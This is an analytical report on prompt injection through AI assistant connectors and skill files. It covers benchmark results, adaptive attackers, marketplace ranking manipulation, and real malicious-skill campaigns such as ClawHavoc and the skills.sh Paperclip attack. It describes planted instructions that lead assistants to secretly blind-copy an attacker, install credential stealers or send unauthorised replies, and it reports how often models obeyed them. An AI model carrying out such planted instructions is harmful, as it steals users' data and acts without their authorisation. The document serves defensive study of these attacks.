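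An attacker has less control with a planted email than with a poisoned tool description. The description can be present in every session, while the email has an effect only if the assistant fetches it. Training models to treat fetched text as data also gives some protection against the email, but this training can't be extended to tool descriptions or skill files.

If the model follows instructions in the email, the attacker can direct the assistant to use any tool it has, not just the mail connector. This could include a tool that searches files or updates customer records.

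In September 2025, the security firm Radware told OpenAI about prompt injection flaws that let attackers steal data through ChatGPT's connectors. OpenAI released a fix for those flaws on 16 December, according to BeyondMachines' *ZombieAgent attack techniques exploit ChatGPT Connectors to steal data*.

Some connectors also pass the user's request to another AI service before returning a result. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* found that 189 of the 487 connectors in Claude's directory appeared to do this. If that service's model reads text written by an outsider, an instruction planted in the text could alter its answer, and the user's assistant would receive that answer as an ordinary result from a connector the user trusts.

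## How often assistants obey planted instructions

How often an attack succeeds depends on the test as well as the model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 followed planted instructions in 26.6% of runs in one test of skill files. It did so in 0.5% of attempts in a public contest that used emails, web pages and code. The two tests put the attacker's text in different places and counted success differently, so either figure is hard to interpret without those details.

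### Planted instructions in skill files

SKILL-INJECT, Schmotz and colleagues' February 2026 benchmark, uses 23 skills for work such as editing documents, taking payments and healthcare. It pairs planted instructions with ordinary user requests in 202 combinations. Of these, 76 use attacks that are harmful in any setting, which the researchers call obvious, and 126 use context-dependent attacks. Each run used an isolated container with only the files for one task. The researchers then used a separate model to judge, from the assistant's output, files and command history, whether it had done the user's task and whether it had done the attacker's.

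The obvious attacks, such as wiping the user's files or sending phishing links to every contact, succeeded in 8.5% to 68.3% of runs, depending on the model. The table also shows results for the context-dependent attacks with no policy, with a policy that forbids the action, and with a policy that permits it. A high figure is good under the permitting policy because the action is allowed.

| Model | Obvious attacks | Context-dependent, no policy | Policy forbids | Policy permits |
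|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | 68.3% | 57.6% | 45.3% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.2% | 67.6% | 56.8% | 85.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.3% | 32.4% | 24.5% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 42.7% | 59.7% | 25.9% | 53.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 42.7% | 46.0% | 42.4% | 68.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.3% | 30.2% | 6.5% | 21.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.9% | 26.6% | 7.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.5% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 12.2% |

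The paper gives conflicting figures for the attacks without a policy. In the text, they range from 41.0% for Haiku 4.5 to 79.0% for Gemini 3 Flash, which fits the abstract's "up to 80%". In the results table, the figures for the same two models are 8.6% and 67.6%. The table is probably more reliable, because it almost exactly matches the averages the researchers report for a separate experiment. However, it covers 139 combinations, not the 126 in their description of the benchmark.

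Haiku's rates may be low partly because it sometimes failed to reach the planted step, rather than because it resisted it. With no policy, it completed only 64.8% of the users' own tasks, compared with 96.1% for Opus 4.5. An assistant can be useful without obeying everything in a skill. GPT-5.2 also completed 96.1% of tasks, but it followed the planted instruction about half as often as the Codex models.

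A policy forbidding the attack reduced how often the eleven models in the full table obeyed, but only from an average of 42.5% to 30.3%. The effect was large for GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 and small for Gemini 3 Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Flash obeyed slightly more often with the policy. The researchers wrote each policy to match the attack it was meant to stop, but an employer writing rules in advance would not know which attack to describe.

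A model that followed policy perfectly would carry out the instruction 0% of the time when the policy forbids it and 100% of the time when the policy permits it, a gap of 100 points. No model reached a gap of even 30 points. Opus 4.5 did worse than chance because it almost never carried out the instruction when the policy permitted it. In one run it did the user's task, refused the extra step and described the policy as malicious text made to look authoritative. The wording may have contributed, since the policies came under a heading in capital letters and ended with an order to comply. But the researchers tried several other headings and closings without much success.

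### Scripts, descriptions and repeated attempts

Attacks succeeded more often when attackers put the harmful step in a script and had the skill refer to it. The success rate rose from 53.8% to 71.8% for context-dependent attacks, and from 53.7% to 62.8% for obvious ones. Many models ran the script without reading it first. Schmotz and colleagues write that scripts added more than 30 percentage points on average, but their table shows gains of only 18 and 9 points.

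Adding a planted sentence to the skill's description also raised the rate. Averaged across three models, it rose from 46.8% to 64.5% without a policy and from 26.1% to 43.7% with a forbidding policy. The planted sentence therefore cancelled most of the policy's benefit. These figures come from the table, which again differs from the text. The overall gain is 14.1 points in the table and 10.6 in the text.

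These are rates for single runs, but an attacker who publishes a skill gets a new chance each time someone uses it. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Obvious attacks worked on Sonnet 4.5 in 46.3% of single runs. At that rate, the chance of at least one success in five independent attempts would be about 95% (1 − 0.537⁵).

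The researchers placed each planted line at five different positions in the same skill file and counted the attack as successful if any of the five runs worked. Against Sonnet 4.5, 66.7% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 46.3% in single runs. The five-position rate would be about 96% if the runs were independent, and would stay at 46.3% if every attack either always worked or always failed. The runs were partly correlated, since a model that refuses to wipe a disk when the order is on line 40 will probably refuse it on line 200 as well. These rates don't give an exact measure of the correlation, because the single-run rate comes from 82 attacks and the five-position rate from 36.

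The position of the planted line significantly affected how often assistants obeyed it, but the user's request did not. This favours the attacker, who controls the file but can't know what the user will ask for.

Repeated attempts also make attacks on Opus 4.5 more likely to succeed. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within a hundred, so some scenarios evidently resisted repeated attacks.

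### A public contest with fetched content

Schmotz and colleagues wrote their own attacks, and note that a real attacker could do better by tailoring an attack to one model and task. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) instead describes a three-week public contest with $40,000 in prizes, which Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 succeeded.

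The contest tested text that an assistant fetches, so it is more relevant to legitimate connectors than to malicious skills. In one scenario, a user asks for a summary of urgent emails, and the inbox contains a marketing message written by the attacker. The attacker has to get the assistant to mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the assistant took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it in its final answer.

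Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still succeeded at least once against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often in scenarios where the assistant called tools, such as those for shopping, finance or healthcare (4.8%), than in those where it wrote code (2.5%) or operated a screen (3.1%).

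Dziemian and colleagues call these rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are in a single turn, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Real attackers usually know less. But the rates also count every failed draft as an attempt, so someone who finds a working attack after thirty failures has a success rate of about 3%, even though they can then send it to thousands of inboxes. The rates are better read as a measure of how much effort an attacker needs.

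In a second experiment, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Opus 4.5 obeyed 2.5% of them, while two of the weakest models obeyed more than half. The 44 attacks in this set that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had originally succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which assistant a victim uses would therefore do best to develop the attack against the strongest model available.

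One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls, worked with only small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. The researchers take this as a sign that models from different companies share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions. More capable models were not reliably safer. Scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant. The developer and its training methods seemed to matter more than capability.

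### Which figures can be compared

Opus 4.5 appears in all of these tests, so its results show how much the method matters.

| Test | Source of the planted text | What the rate counts | Rate for Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SKILL-INJECT, context-dependent attacks without a policy | Skill file | Single runs | 26.6% |
| SKILL-INJECT, obvious attacks | Skill file | Single runs | 15.9% |
| Public contest | Fetched content | All attempts, including failed drafts | 0.5% |
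| Rerun of attacks that worked in the contest | Fetched content | Single runs | 2.5% |
| Gray Swan benchmark of strong attacks | Not specified by The Decoder | First attempt; within 100 attempts | 4.7%; 63% |

Models can be ranked within a row but not across rows. The 26.6% rate for skills and the 0.5% rate for emails come from different tests, so the roughly fiftyfold gap doesn't show that skills are fifty times as dangerous. The contest required concealment in most scenarios and counted beginners' failed attempts, while some of SKILL-INJECT's context-dependent instructions would be legitimate in many offices. The gap fits the argument that models trust skill files more than fetched text, but it doesn't measure how much more.

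### Newer models

Developers have since replaced every model tested in SKILL-INJECT and the contest. The best comparison of later models uses a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its contests in the first half of 2026, with attacks that had worked on several models. Two safety reports from early September include results from it, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra are the predecessors of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's report also covers Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, which came before Gemini 4.

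| Model | Attack success within 15 attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8% | Anthropic |
| Claude Fable 5 | 6.5% | Anthropic |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | OpenAI |

Anthropic's and OpenAI's figures are nearly comparable, since they come from 1,804 and 1,810 attacks drawn from the same contests. But OpenAI's result is for a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, whereas Gray Swan tested the Claude models without their special protections against prompt injection. Such differences could explain the gap between 8.5% and 9.2%, but not the fall from 27.0% to 8.5% between two OpenAI models.

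Comparisons between versions of the benchmark are less reliable. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts, also from Gray Swan's tests. In September Anthropic reported 4.8% for the same model, using a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. Google has published less data that outsiders could compare. VentureBeat noted that the safety documentation for Gemini 3 described improvements over earlier models but gave no absolute attack success rates.

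The benchmark's tool-use scenarios are the most relevant to someone whose assistant reads mail through a connector. No attack in these scenarios succeeded against Fable 5.1, even within 15 attempts. Most of its failures came when it operated a computer through the screen.

OpenAI also reports results from its own automated attacker. Astra failed to resist 0.21% of indirect attacks, down from 3.77% for the previous model. OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker of the same kind, so this result is probably more flattering than Gray Swan's. The company has retired an older test of injection through connectors because recent models nearly always pass it. In another test, OpenAI left instructions on a simulated message board encouraging the assistant to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs and Astra in none.

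TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 had a low failure rate against attacks typed into the chat and a higher one against attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, as attacks through extensions do.

### When the attacker adapts

Gray Swan's benchmark replays a fixed set of attacks, and developers improve their models with such attacks in mind. Anthropic warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security, so it also used Shade, a Gray Swan program that refines its attacks by learning from its failures. In the coding test, Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each.

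A new, stronger version of Shade succeeded in 56.87% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. It succeeded in 90.93% of attempts against Opus 5, although that model does well on the fixed benchmark. Probes that check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them reduced the rates to 12.80% for Fable 5.1 and 18.21% for Opus 5. Shade had practised on the test scenarios, an advantage few real attackers would have. Anthropic regards the result as a stress test rather than a forecast.

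All the successful attacks in the Fable 5.1 test worked on an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's system passes requests to that model when a safety filter flags them as possibly involving hacking, as happened with about 64% of the requests in this test. Fable 5.1 answered 2,826 requests itself and obeyed no planted instructions. This is strong evidence of progress, but the filter did not select requests at random, and the ones it removed may have included the most effective attacks. In any case, users are exposed to the whole system, including Opus 4.8.

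These tests mostly use fetched text, so they don't measure how the newest models would treat a plausible extra step in a skill. A backup step, for example, can look the same whether an employer or an attacker wrote it. Claude Fable 5 strongly resisted poisoned tool descriptions in Shaikh and Montaruli's test, which is encouraging, but those attacks followed published patterns.

### Is the weakness permanent?

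In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) use that ambiguity to argue that better training will never be enough. They start with an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no order to the assistant, so a defence that looks for instructions hidden in data has nothing to find. Whether the email is an attack depends on whether the approval is real. An assistant that ignores all such claims can't do its job, because some of them are true.

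They turn this into a short proof. Suppose the assistant could be in either of two situations. In one, the head of department approved the refund and paying it is right. In the other, an attacker invented the approval. Everything the assistant can see, including the results of any checks it has made, is the same in both, so it must pay with the same probability, *p*, in each. Its chance of obeying the attacker is *p*, and its chance of wrongly refusing the honest request is 1 − *p*. These add up to 1, so at least one is 50% or more. More training can change *p*, but it can't make both errors small.

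The proof is sound, but its scope is narrow. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian state that it doesn't establish that every deployment has such a pair of situations. If the assistant can look up the approval in the company's finance system, the two situations no longer look the same and the result doesn't apply. The proof also doesn't show how common these cases are. If one request in a thousand depends on a claim that nobody can check, an assistant could refuse all of those and still handle the rest correctly. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian predict, but don't prove, that such cases will become more common as assistants work with less supervision.

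Experiments show that current defences miss emails that claim the assistant already has permission to act. Researchers wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed only in whether one clause claimed that the user's assistant had permission to reply. Two widely used injection detectors could barely tell the versions apart, scoring 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A Llama model trained to resist prompt injection did worse than the ordinary version. When the user had asked only for a summary, it sent an unauthorised reply to 88.2% of the emails claiming permission, compared with 54.0% for the ordinary model.

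The researchers then had one model write emails to deceive another and revise each email that failed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had sent an unauthorised reply to 0.67% of the original emails. Once the attacker could revise, it did so in 96.7% of the scenarios, and the attacker's first email was enough in 61.4%. The most common trick was to add a fake earlier message from the user to the quoted part of the thread. The same emails worked on GPT-5.4 in 63.3% of cases.

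The two sets of tests measure different things, so this result doesn't contradict the low rates for newer models. Gray Swan's attacks try to make the model do things such as steal data or destroy files, which a careful model can often recognise as something the user wouldn't want. The emails in the second experiment asked for a routine confirmation, and the only thing wrong with sending one was that the user hadn't authorised it. A model can become very good at spotting the first kind of attack and still be easy to deceive with the second. The second kind usually does less harm, although a confirmation can commit a company to a contract.

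The setup also favoured the attacker. The system prompt told the assistant to send email directly whenever that seemed appropriate and not to ask the user first. The proof no longer applies if the assistant makes checks such as asking the user or searching the user's sent mail for the quoted message. In another of their experiments, a colleague's email combined an authorised request with an unauthorised request to message an outsider, and a plain rule was enough to stop some models from sending that message. GPT-5.4 sent it in 34% of cases, but never did when the user added that outside communication needed their approval. With the same rule, GPT-5.2's rate fell from 65% to 12%.

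Assistants' resistance to recognisable attacks has improved greatly within a year and may improve further, so the evidence doesn't support the strongest reading of the paper's title, that assistants will keep obeying planted instructions at close to present rates. The argument does rule out a model that accepts every honest instruction and rejects every false one from the text alone. This limit especially affects skills. In the earlier example of the expense-claims skill, even a model that read the file perfectly would need other information, such as a list of approved recipients, to know whether the outside accountant is real. The Decoder reported a 0% success rate for attacks on Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios, but noted in the same article that OpenAI had also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

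## How malicious extensions reach users

The tests in the previous section started with the planted text already in the model's input, but a real attacker first has to publish an extension and get someone to install it. Most of the evidence about this stage concerns skills, whose marketplaces grew quickly. The marketplace skillsmp listed 15,082 skills in December 2025 and 73,193 a month later, according to crawls cited in *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026).

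### Getting listed

In early February 2026, anyone with a SKILL.md file and a GitHub account at least a week old could publish a skill on ClawHub without prior review. The age rule delays attackers who need new accounts, but one account can publish many skills. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), a report from the security company Snyk, describes a publisher who used a program to produce more than 40 malicious skills that followed the same pattern.

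Removing a skill doesn't necessarily stop its publisher. Snyk's *Inside the 'clawdhub' Malicious Campaign* describes a skill that posed as ClawHub's official tool for managing skills. It was removed on 3 February, but a variant with a nearly identical name stayed up and had almost 100 installations when Snyk wrote about it.

Skills.sh, a marketplace run by the software company Vercel, lists skills without requiring developers to upload them. According to *Context Matters* (2026), the skills stay in outside repositories, which are project folders that developers keep on sites such as GitHub. A skill's author can therefore keep editing the files after the marketplace has listed them.

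### Stars, downloads and search position

Users choosing between skills rarely read the code, so they rely on the name and the number of downloads and stars. *SkillProbe* (2026) notes that users often mistake a high download count for high quality. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that attackers can inflate these counts, and report that many malicious skills had significant download counts before they were removed.

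Stars are also easy to misread because GitHub users give them to a whole repository, which may hold hundreds of skills by different people. A skill added to a popular repository today can appear beside a star count that reflects several years of other people's work.

Attackers can also influence search results. A marketplace's search engine typically converts the user's query and each skill's text into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. It ranks the skills by how close they are to the query. In *Under the Hood of SKILL.md*, Saha, Faghih and Feizi (2026) tested whether adding a few words could raise a skill's ranking. They appended about 20 tokens, roughly 1% of the file's length, to the SKILL.md of each of 100 popular ClawHub skills in five categories (email, travel, tax, health and prompts).

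To find the words, a small model generated continuations and a program kept the four that scored best against the target query, repeating this until it reached the 20-token limit. The method needs only the scores, not access to the search model's inner workings. It produced strings of loosely related words that would look odd to a person but didn't change what the skill did.

The altered skill scored higher than the original in 86.14% of cases with an embedding model from OpenAI. When the researchers ranked it against the top 20 skills in its category, it reached the top ten in 80% of cases and the top three in 56%. Chance alone would put a skill in the top ten about half the time and in the top three about 15% of the time, so the top-three result is stronger evidence.

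The attack depended on knowing which search model to target. When the researchers chose the words using a different embedding model, the skills reached OpenAI's top ten in about 50% of cases, no better than chance. With a method that also used the other model's inner workings, they reached it in 60–62% of cases.

ClawHub's ranking takes more than meaning into account. Saha and colleagues modelled it with this formula:

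score = word match + similarity of meaning + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Because of the logarithm, the first downloads raise the score much more than later ones. If it is a natural logarithm, going from no downloads to 579, the average in a sample of 3,000 ClawHub skills, adds about 0.51 to the score. Going from 579 to 41,665, the highest total among the 100 skills in the study, adds another 0.34. An attacker who can fake a few hundred downloads therefore gets most of the ranking benefit that a very popular skill gets from its downloads.

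Under this formula, altered skills with 579 downloads beat the baseline in 74.14% of cases. The researchers also ran a test with the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, starting from no downloads. The altered versions won 94% of the time at launch and 40% an hour later, presumably because differences in downloads had begun to affect the rankings. Saha and colleagues calculated all these rankings themselves and did not publish any malicious skills on ClawHub, so the real search engine may rank skills differently.

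### When the assistant chooses

The assistant may pick the skill instead of the user. The security company Koi published an audit of the ClawHub marketplace in the voice of an OpenClaw assistant, and describes that assistant as regularly installing new skills from there. Even when a person installs the skills, an assistant with several similar ones has to choose which to use for a given request.

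In a second experiment, Saha and colleagues had an assistant choose between two skills that did the same thing, after adding a sentence to the description of one of them. The sentence was a claim that the skill was the best for the job, an instruction to choose it, a statement that it was actively maintained, or an assurance that it was secure. Each model made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills, four types of sentence and five user requests for each skill.

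All four models tested, including GPT-5, preferred the altered skill. They picked it in 77.6% of trials on average, compared with the 50% expected if the wording made no difference, and Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3-235B chose it more than 80% of the time. Boasts and direct orders were the most effective changes to the wording.

The sentence may not explain the whole effect. According to the paper, the two skills differed only in that sentence, but in its examples the altered skill also has "-pro" added to its name. A model might pick "travel-manager-pro" over "travel-manager" regardless of the description. An attacker can choose both the name and the description, so the practical danger is much the same, but the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

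An attacker can promote a skill in two ways by editing the text of its file, without adding malicious code. Words added to the body can raise the skill's ranking in marketplace searches, and praise for the skill in its description can lead the model to use it.

### The ClawHub campaign

In early February 2026, Koi examined all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

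The campaign's skills covered subjects that many people might search for. They included 111 cryptocurrency tools, 57 YouTube utilities, and 17 skills that claimed to work with Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive. Another 29 had names like that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped the name.

Their documentation looked professional, but its "Prerequisites" section told the reader to install something first. Windows users had to download an archive and run the program inside it. Mac users had to copy a command from a web page and paste it into Terminal, the app for typing commands to the computer. The command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets, and files from the Desktop and Documents folders.

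Koi reported its findings to ClawHub and kept scanning. By 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Their number had more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share had fallen from 12% to under 8% because the marketplace had grown faster. A later news report, cited by Saha and colleagues, put the total at 1,184.

Bitdefender estimated that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks carried malicious payloads, according to Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

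These totals count skills, not attackers. *MalSkillBench* (2026) analysed 703 malicious skills collected from public ClawHub repositories and found that they reflected a few large campaigns. A campaign that uploads the same trick under 300 names looks like 300 separate threats, though the duplicates do make it more likely that a user's search will turn up one of them.

### Tricking a person or instructing an assistant

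Much of what researchers found on ClawHub was ordinary malware packaged as skills. The ClawHavoc instructions directed Mac users to paste a command into Terminal. This attack could succeed without misleading the model, and the same instructions could have appeared on a fake download page.

Some skills contained the malicious code themselves. Koi found two that searched a betting site as advertised but also opened a hidden connection that let the attacker control the user's computer. A normal search was enough to trigger the code.

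A planted instruction works by getting the model to carry out the attack. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an email skill containing an instruction to blind-copy an attacker on the user's messages without asking permission or mentioning it. The skill needed no malicious program, because the assistant could send the copies with its own mail tool.

Liu, Chen and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills in two marketplaces. Of these, 110 fetched and ran outside code without trying to override the assistant's instructions, 16 tried to override the instructions without fetching code, and eight did both. *MalSkillBench* likewise describes most of its ClawHub sample as familiar software supply-chain abuse moved into skills. In *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026), the two main goals among 82 hidden malicious skills were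 stealing credentials and installing malware, and prompt injection was a separate, smaller class.

Snyk's figures seem to contradict this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found prompt injection in 91% of their 76 confirmed malicious skills, always together with malicious code. Much of the difference is probably due to definitions. Snyk counts any hidden or deceptive instruction outside the skill's stated purpose, whereas the other study counted only attempts to bypass the assistant's constraints, which it found in 16 skills. An instruction to install an unnecessary "helper" program could meet Snyk's definition but not the narrower one.

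Depending on the product, a fake prerequisite in SKILL.md can trick the user into installing it or act as a planted instruction to the model. The model also reads the file's "Prerequisites" section, and if the assistant can run commands, it may install the fake prerequisite itself.

These two kinds of attack need different defences. Training a model to resist planted instructions won't protect a user who pastes the attacker's command into Terminal. Antivirus software may catch the program that the command installs, but there is no program to catch when the attack is only a written instruction telling the assistant to send blind copies of emails.

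### The skills.sh campaign

In August 2026, Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* described a campaign that used an assistant to install malware. The campaign mainly targeted users of Paperclip, an AI tool that includes skills from its developers.

On 2 July, the attacker registered a web address and a GitHub organisation with names similar to the real project's, and copied the project's entire code, including the skills. The first installs appeared on skills.sh on 5 July, when the skills were still clean copies. Six days later, the attacker added a malicious setup guide to seven places in the repository.

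The main skill files still described legitimate tasks, but they told the assistant to open the guide when Paperclip needed installing. The harmful command was in the guide, so a reviewer who read only SKILL.md would not have seen it. The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported version and instructed the assistant to download and run a program. That program checked more than 100 locations for passwords, access keys and similar secrets, and sent whatever it found to the attacker.

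The skills kept their listings and install totals when their contents changed. On the day of the change, the family was eighth on the marketplace's list of trending skills, with 46,600 installs across six skills. By 2 August the combined total had passed 1.7 million.

Zenity Labs points out that the 1.7 million total counts installs on skills.sh rather than people, and that it adds up several skills from the same repository. Individual skills repeatedly showed counts near 300,000. If people usually installed these skills together, the number of separate installations might have been closer to 300,000 than to 1.7 million. Automated or repeated installs could mean that even fewer people were affected, and some early users would have received clean copies. Zenity Labs doesn't know how many victims there were.

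The attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code. Security researchers spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The altered skills stayed on skills.sh for 22 days. After Zenity Labs reported them, Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories within 12 hours, though copies may remain on users' computers and other sites.

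Zenity (2026) announced its research on malicious skills together with a free service for analysing them, so it had an interest in drawing attention to the problem. But its account of this campaign includes dates, file changes and network addresses that others can check, so how the campaign worked is better established than how many people it affected.

### A test skill on Instagram

The Paperclip campaign targeted developers, but in June 2026 the security company AIR reported an experiment aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers. AIR's skill, brand-landingpage, offered to build a web page with Google's design tool Stitch. AIR made the skill look trustworthy and then changed what it did (The Hacker News, 2026).

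AIR first submitted the skill to an existing repository with 156 skills and about 36,000 stars. The maintainers accepted it after a few days. The skill then appeared with the repository's stars, so AIR did not need to persuade anyone to star the skill itself.

The skill contained instructions for the assistant to install a Stitch component by following the documentation on an outside website. AIR owned the site, whose address resembled one Google might use. At first, the link led to Google's own documentation, and every scanner AIR tried marked the skill as safe.

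AIR then advertised the skill on Instagram. People who saw the ad installed it and began using it for work. Once enough people were using it, AIR replaced the page behind the link with one containing instructions for the assistant to download and run a script.

The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else. AIR used these messages to count the assistants it had reached, and reported about 26,000, some on corporate accounts. A criminal could have used the same access to read files or move data, within the assistant's limits.

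The 26,000 figure comes only from AIR, which was launching its own managed marketplace for skills and promoted it at the end of its write-up. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* points out that nobody has independently confirmed the number, the presence of corporate accounts or AIR's claim that it could have taken full control of every assistant. Neither news account breaks the total down by how people found the skill, so the total doesn't show how effective the Instagram ad was.

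AIR's method is more convincing than the number. It combined a borrowed star count, an ordinary advertisement and a page AIR could rewrite, none of which required a technical breakthrough. AIR also reached people who may never browse a skill marketplace. A salesperson who installs a tool from an Instagram ad might not know that it came from a repository or depended on an outside page.

The Paperclip attacker and AIR both added the harmful step only after people had begun installing their skills. In the Paperclip campaign, a user could have found the change by comparing the repository's files from before and after 11 July. In AIR's experiment, the skill's own files did not change, so a user would also have had to check the outside page.

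### How common are malicious skills?

The five estimates compared below range from about one skill in four to fewer than one in 600, largely because the studies count different things. The highest comes from *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of skills. The lowest comes from Liu, Chen and colleagues, a team with the same lead author, who counted only skills they had confirmed to be malicious. *MalSkills* (2026) is near the low end, with 400 confirmed cases among about 150,000 skills.

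| Study | Skills examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 from skills.rest and skillsmp | At least one vulnerability | 8,126 (26.1%) |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 3,984, mostly from ClawHub | At least one critical issue | 534 (13.4%) |
| Koi | 2,857 from ClawHub | Judged malicious | 341 (11.9%) |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 from seven marketplaces | Flagged, then confirmed malicious by reviewers | 400 (about 0.3%) |
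| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 from skills.rest and skillsmp | Malicious behaviour confirmed by running and reviewing the skill | 157 (0.16%) |

Later papers sometimes give the wrong denominator for the first result. Li and colleagues, for example, write that Liu, Wang and colleagues scanned 42,447 skills and found vulnerabilities in 26.1%. The researchers collected that many but analysed only 31,132, after removing duplicates, very short files, skills not in English and skills whose repositories no longer existed. They found vulnerabilities in 8,126 skills, which is 26.1% of those analysed but 19.1% of those collected. The exclusions could also leave out some malicious skills, since marketplaces and code hosts may already have deleted the worst ones.

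The researchers define "vulnerability" broadly, to include deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous in some circumstances, and they state that their method can't reliably tell these apart. A skill can count as vulnerable because it uses another developer's software without specifying a version. That is poor practice, because a later version might be malicious, but it doesn't mean the skill's author wants to harm anyone.

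For example, the method flagged 67.4% of the skills for security testing, a category that includes legitimate tools for probing a company's defences, which have to do many things that malware does. The study's narrower figure of 5.2%, for patterns that "strongly" suggest malicious intent, is also based on what the skills contain, not on evidence of what their developers intended.

Liu, Chen and colleagues went further and ran the suspicious skills. Their automated checks flagged 4,287 of the 98,380, and they ran each of these in an isolated environment with fake passwords and access keys, monitoring whether it sent them anywhere or did anything else it hadn't declared. This left 762 skills, which two researchers examined by hand. They confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 27 of those first flagged. Most of the others they examined were harmless tools with security-related functions.

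That count is probably too low. Each test run lasted at most 60 seconds, so a skill that waited longer before acting could escape detection. The researchers checked a sample of 413 unconfirmed skills and found that 1.9% were attacks they had missed. If the same rate held for all 4,130 unconfirmed skills, about 80 of them would be malicious, raising the overall rate from 0.16% to about 0.24%. Another 93.2% of the sample contained code or instructions that had not activated during the test. The paper doesn't establish how many of those were malicious, so the true rate could be even higher.

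Some confirmed cases may not be criminal. One was a near-exact copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill, with three lines added. It closely resembles the backup-script demonstration by Schmotz and colleagues, so someone may have posted a copy of the researchers' example, which would still be unsafe to install.

One publisher made 85 of the 157 confirmed malicious extensions, using the same template to impersonate a different brand each time. Marketplaces removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

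On ClawHub in February 2026, the gap between the shares of suspicious and malicious skills was much smaller. Snyk's scan flagged suspicious downloads in 10.9% of skills there, and Koi judged 11.9% malicious at about the same time. Almost all the skills Koi judged malicious told users to download something, so many of Snyk's critical findings were probably real attacks. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues confirmed only 76 malicious skills, but they hadn't had time to review everything their scanner flagged. Because the ClawHub rates were measured during a large campaign, they can't be applied to marketplaces in general, and the 0.16% rate can't be applied to ClawHub that month.

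The broadest figures are the easiest to misread. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found 1,467 skills with security issues of some kind, including careless handling of passwords. Snyk called these "1467 malicious payloads" in the title of its own announcement, as Saha and colleagues cite it.

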